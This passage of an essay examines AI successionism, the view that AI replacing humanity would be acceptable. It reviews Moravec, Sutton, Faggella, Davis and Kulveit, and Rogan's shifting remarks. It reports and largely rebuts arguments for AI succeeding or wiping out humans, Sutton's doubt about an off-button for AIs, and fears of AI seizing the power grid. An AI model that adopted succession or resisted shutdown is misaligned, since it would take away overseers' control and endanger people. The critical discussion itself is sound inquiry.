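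Gigaom describes Butler as seeming "positively ecstatic" about the machines. He does in the middle of the letter, where he imagines them free of jealousy, greed and shame, but he ends by calling for "war to the death" and the destruction of every machine. If anyone replies that this is impossible, he says, it proves that people are already enslaved. That doesn't follow, because people might refuse to destroy their machines simply because they find them useful. It is also hard to know how seriously he meant any of this, since the letter also anticipates steam engines flirting and getting married.

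Marshall McLuhan, a Canadian media theorist, published an earlier version of the idea in *Understanding Media* (1964), where he wrote that humans become "the sex organs of the machine world", as bees are for plants. A bee carries pollen between flowers while looking for food, which helps the plants reproduce and develop new forms. McLuhan thought people do the same for machines and get wealth and the satisfaction of their desires in return. Rogan also compares humans to bees, but he means bees making a hive for themselves, not bees helping another kind of organism reproduce. McLuhan's comparison also has no point at which humans finish the job, because the bees' role continues for as long as the plants reproduce.

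Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, did expect such a moment. In *Mind Children* (1988), he predicted that robots would match and then surpass human intelligence. He regarded them as humanity's offspring, who would benefit their parents for a while and then go their own way, as ordinary children do, while humans faded out. Moravec was calm about this, unlike Butler in his last paragraph and Musk in 2014.

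He also described a way for people to go with their children. A robot surgeon would scan a conscious patient's brain one thin layer at a time, build a computer simulation of each layer, and let the patient compare the simulation with the original before removing the tissue. By the end, the skull would be empty and the patient's mind would be running on a computer. Philosophers still dispute whether the result would be the same person or only a convincing copy. Moravec had put both futures Rogan asked Musk about, merging and being replaced, into one book thirty years before their conversation, though similar wording doesn't show that Rogan or Musk took anything from these writers.

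## Whether humans should welcome a successor

Moravec expected robots to replace people and was calm about it. This attitude is now called successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence. *Alignment and succession*, an essay first published on the blog No Set Gauge, credits Andrew Critch with naming it.

People who expect AI to succeed humans differ in how they feel about it. Some simply predict it, as Butler did before demanding the destruction of every machine. Others think it would be bad but are resigned to it. Musk sounded resigned in 2018, when he told Rogan he had become fatalistic. Successionists approve of it, and some of them try to bring it about. A person can work on AI without working for succession, since they may want AI to remain a tool.

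Successionists also differ over what they approve of. Under what *Alignment and succession* calls "control successionism", AI makes the important decisions about the future in place of humans. Under "experiential successionism", no humans or other organic life need exist, because a universe containing only AIs could be as good as this one or better. Someone can accept rule by AI and still insist that humans exist to enjoy the future. The Culture novels, Musk's favorite vision of the future, depict something close to this.

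### Sutton's pride and Faggella's condition

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, shared the 2024 Turing Award with Andrew Barto for their work on reinforcement learning. In the interview *Richard Sutton*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession is inevitable. His argument has four parts: no government or organization can decide for all of humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Sutton thinks those beings could be AIs or "augmented humans", so his forecast covers merger as well as replacement.

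Sutton acknowledges that all four parts could be true and the result could still be terrible. He gives separate reasons for welcoming a successor. He said that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and that AI is a great success in that effort. He also takes what he calls the point of view of the universe, in which dust became stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing designed beings. Humans can have children without understanding how intelligence works, but Sutton expects people to understand the minds they design and to change them deliberately. He told Patel that "we should be proud" of this. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, he likewise recommends "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

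Sutton's point about design doesn't fit current AI well. Developers design the training process, but they understand only part of what goes on inside the models it produces. The order of his four stages also doesn't show that the latest is the best or that people have to be proud of it, since the darkness after the stars burn out will come later still.

Sutton said people can choose whether to see AIs as offspring to celebrate or as something alien and horrifying. Patel replied that kinship wouldn't settle the matter, because Nazis were human too, and people would worry about handing power to the next generation if they learned it would be Nazi. Sutton said he was open to change because he thought the present situation was "pretty bad". Patel pointed out that a Russian who disliked the tsar still had good reason to ask what kind of change was coming. He suggested giving AI sound values, as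 parents try to do with children. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to give it, but he agreed that any change should be voluntary.

If succession is inevitable, it seems it can't also be voluntary, because people who object couldn't refuse it. Sutton may not require consent. In a Wall Street Journal essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, the writer asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity, and he answered, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA." That may be true, but people who oppose human extinction are usually concerned about the humans rather than their DNA. Sutton also asked whether any parent would want a button that turns off a misbehaving child. Parents manage without one partly because children start out weak and grow up among adults who can restrain them.

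Daniel Faggella, unlike Sutton, requires that a successor be worthy. On his podcast, *The Trajectory*, he asks researchers and policy leaders what comes after man and how people should define and create a "worthy successor". Yampolskiy described these discussions to Rogan. Someone could share Faggella's hope and still oppose every AI project now under way, because an AI could fail to be worthy. One guest in the series, the cosmologist Brian Thomas Swimme, regards humanity as one expression of a much larger creative process, not as the center of value.

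It is hard to say what would make a successor worthy. *Alignment and succession* considers several scientific-sounding answers and finds that maximizing any of them leads to absurd results. One measure of complexity is highest for random noise, and entropy is highest when everything is a dispersed cloud of gas. The essay accuses Faggella of avoiding the problem by inventing a word, "potentia". A reader who likes Faggella's work replied that potentia is not a quantity to maximize, and that the series questions whether humans must stay in charge without presupposing that AIs should take over. That is a fair defense of asking the question, but Faggella's condition protects people only if they can check whether an AI meets it while they can still turn the AI off.

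### A meaning for the bootloader

Musk's phrase makes humanity sound like a means to something else. In *The Silicon Man* (Arena, March 2026), Ginevra Davis argues that being such a means could be the meaning of human life. She imagines aliens who reach Earth 10,000 years from now and find only a superintelligence, working on projects that humans would probably find strange. The scenario raises the question of whether the vanished humans had a purpose.

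Davis thinks something can have a purpose without a designer, as a finch's beak has the purpose of cracking nuts. Like Musk in his debate with Ma, Davis argues that biology had to come before computers, because no natural process is precise enough to make a computer chip. This explains the order of events, but to call it a purpose, Davis, like Rogan, wrongly infers a purpose from an outcome. The beak's purpose is to crack nuts because doing so helped finches survive, but AI did nothing for early humans.

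Davis recognizes that people wouldn't accept just any purpose as the meaning of life, and illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose humans learned that aliens in a nearby galaxy had bred them for food. They would know their purpose, but few would embrace being eaten as the meaning of their lives. Likewise, even if Rogan could prove that producing AI is humanity's task, people could reasonably ask why they should want to finish it.

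Davis answers that building superintelligence, unlike being food, fits what people want the meaning of life to be: cosmic in scale, connected with their daily lives and morally good. Superintelligence would be cosmic enough, since even those who expect it to kill everyone expect it to spread through the universe. It would also connect with daily life, because companies train AI on an enormous amount of human writing, and almost everyone who has posted online leaves a small trace in the result. Davis is least sure about goodness, but sees no reason to assume that silicon minds would have worse moral judgment than carbon ones. Humans are surely not the best possible beings, and a greater mind might discover what is valuable in the universe.

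Leaving a personal trace in a successor is not much of a consolation, because an alien that ate humans would also be partly made of them. Davis also wants a meaning of life to guide how people spend their time, but this one would give a nurse or a farmer little guidance.

Finally, Davis argues that building superintelligence is a bet that existence has a point. If real goodness exists in the universe, digital minds should be able to find it. If it doesn't, even an AI that turned everything into paperclips, the standard example of a pointless goal, would destroy nothing of value.

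This leaves out the possibility that things matter because someone cares about them. A child's happiness matters to the child and her parents, whether or not the universe has a purpose, and an AI that killed them would destroy something of great value. An AI might also know what is good and not care, just as a con man can understand honesty without being honest. Davis's example of lost faith is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who at 17 called building superintelligence the "Interim Meaning of Life" and later became known for warning that it would destroy everything people care about. Davis says Yudkowsky changed his mind because he decided that nothing has intrinsic meaning. But Yudkowsky's later writing argues that human values are worth protecting and that not every intelligent mind would share them.

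### Reasons to refuse

Carlson argued bluntly against welcoming a successor, telling Rogan that if a technology is bad for people, they should stop it at once. He assumed that human interests decide the matter. Rogan questioned that assumption by replying that Carlson's argument makes sense if humans are the end of the evolutionary chain, but he also changed the subject from what is good to what comes next. Humans may well have successors and still have good reason to protect themselves. Carlson's argument needs evidence that AI is bad for people overall, since a technology that endangers them may also cure their diseases.

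Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly challenged Musk over the same assumption. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard them argue, wrote in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page saw digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Page accused Musk of being "speciesist", meaning that he treated other beings as inferior because they were made of silicon. Musk has said he accepted the label. These accounts come from Musk and others who heard the argument, not from Page.

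Page's accusation would be serious if Musk had said that an AI's suffering doesn't count. But people can take an AI's interests seriously and still refuse to be replaced by it. *Why I am not a successionist* concedes that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that requires biological humans. It still opposes succession, based on a preference for one's own kind, which it compares to preferring family members over strangers with similar traits. Yampolskiy expressed the same preference when he told Rogan that he is "biased for humans."

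A preference for humans needs limits, since racists also say they prefer their own kind. People may favor their families, but they may not harm strangers to do so. Partiality toward humans can therefore justify refusing to build a successor, because no successor exists yet to be wronged, but it is a poor excuse for mistreating an AI that already exists and can suffer.

*Alignment and succession* presents an objection to welcoming a successor that doesn't depend on loyalty to humans. In its example, a walker in a forest meets a "forest successionist", who offers to replace the trees with plastic plants and the birds with drones. The walker says she prefers real plants. When asked why, she says they grow, smell nice, rustle in the wind and have bugs living in them. The successionist promises plastic plants with more of each quality and calls her attachment to the old ones backward. But her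 list is incomplete, and someone who maximizes everything on it can destroy whatever she forgot to mention. The essay expresses doubt that anyone could define happiness or love well enough to trust an AI with the definition.

Readers of the essay objected that forests can improve. One noted that loggers have cut 96 percent of the old-growth redwoods on the West Coast and that a fungus has nearly wiped out the American chestnut. This reader imagined a superforest that had no mosquitoes and had trees as big as redwoods, some bearing peaches, with natural handholds for climbing. Another reader thought the forest successionist was clearly right, and felt no more attached to humans living 10,000 years from now than to AIs living then.

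The superforest is a good reply to the plastic plants, which made the objection too easy. But the superforest is better for the people who walk in it, who like peaches and hate mosquitoes. Replacing humanity would leave no people for things to be better for. If a successor had experiences of its own, the future could be good for it instead. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether AIs would experience anything, and nobody has a reliable test for that.

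### Where Rogan stands

On episode 2331, in June 2025, Rogan was appalled by a federal bill's proposal to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate removed the proposal the following month. His reaction is hard to reconcile with approval of succession. It also doesn't fit resignation very well, because someone who believed that nobody could slow AI down would have little reason to object to a ban on regulating it.

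In March 2026 Rogan told Michael Pollan that technology executives suggest AI may be conscious because they want to keep building it. "They're thinking about yachts," he said, according to Rude Vulture. But in the same conversation he argued that consciousness needn't be biological, because if the brain works like an antenna that tunes into consciousness, people could make other antennas. He compared current AI to a single-celled organism becoming a multicelled one.

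In July 2026 Rogan worried about a few people controlling a "digital god". That September he told his guest Sam Morril, "I think we're in trouble" (West, 2026, *Controversial Podcaster Joe Rogan Issues Terrifying Warning About Future of AI*). He compared AI to *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* and George Orwell's *1984* "on steroids". He said people think the problem is manageable while AI systems are only breaking into websites, "but what about when they take over the power grid?"

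A successionist could share some of these fears, because they are about what people will do with AI. Someone might dread a surveillance state and still welcome an AI that nobody controlled. But Rogan also mentioned *The Terminator* as a warning, and in that film the machines try to exterminate humanity. He predicts succession, and he often sounds fascinated by it and sometimes resigned to it. He has not approved of it, so on this record he is not a successionist.

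### Whether the caterpillar helps the idea spread

Rogan could still make successionism more attractive to other people. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Jan Kulveit (2025) suggests how such ideas spread. Most people who build advanced AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous, but they also want to think of themselves as good. Other people find it sad to become obsolete and frightening to think about extinction. They would like to be on the winning side of history, and they have learned from the past few centuries that technology usually makes life better. Kulveit thinks these conflicts make people receptive to any story that resolves them, whether or not it is true.

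Kulveit argues that people build stories in favor of a successor from older ideas. Some of these ideas make humanity seem less worth keeping, and others present AIs as humanity's children or their arrival as destiny. He also notes that people arguing for succession often move from the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be desirable to the much stronger claim that whatever kind is likely to happen would be good.

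The caterpillar claim fits much of this account. It makes replacement sound natural, because caterpillars do turn into something else, and inevitable, because a caterpillar can't decide to stop. It also gives obsolescence a meaning, since the caterpillar has done its job, and makes it seem like nothing to mourn. A listener who at first only expected humans to be replaced might come away feeling that this was fine, without having heard an argument for it.

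The caterpillar image would be more comforting to a bystander who feels unable to affect what happens than to AI developers. Kulveit says developers need a story in which they are the heroes, but a caterpillar that doesn't know what it is doing deserves neither credit nor blame. Rogan has given roughly the same explanation as Kulveit for the behavior of AI executives, that they adopt a belief because it lets them carry on, though he thinks their motive is money and Kulveit emphasizes unease.

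In the comments on *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, one reader objected that this kind of explanation works against almost any belief. For instance, people may worry about AI risk because they enjoy feeling that they know a terrible secret, but that doesn't make the worry mistaken. Kulveit replied that successionism is unusual because it doesn't help anyone predict events or solve practical problems, and almost no philosophers endorse the forms he discusses. He thinks few people reach it by careful reasoning, because questions about ultimate value are so hard that people can find a profound-sounding argument for nearly anything.

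A belief can be both comforting and true, so the objection holds, and the case against successionism has to rest on arguments about value and consent. Kulveit's account is also untested, but researchers could check his prediction that the tension is strongest among people socially closest to AI development. If he is right, successionism should be more common among them than among similar people in other industries, and most common among those who feel the tension most.

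No one has shown that Rogan influenced successionists. Davis mentions him only as the host of a podcast where Musk warns about AI, and Kulveit doesn't mention him. The ideas they discuss are also older than Rogan's caterpillar comparison. Moravec was calling robots humanity's children in the 1980s, and by the 1990s a Californian group called the extropians was looking forward to superintelligence. Rogan has exposed a very large audience to a similar idea, but many of those listeners have also heard him say that it frightens him.

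*Alignment and succession* describes successionists as still few but increasingly influential among people who shape AI. Public opinion seems to lean against them. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, most American adults said developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or should never build it. The survey was about safety, however, and someone who wants AI to be safe first might still welcome a successor later.
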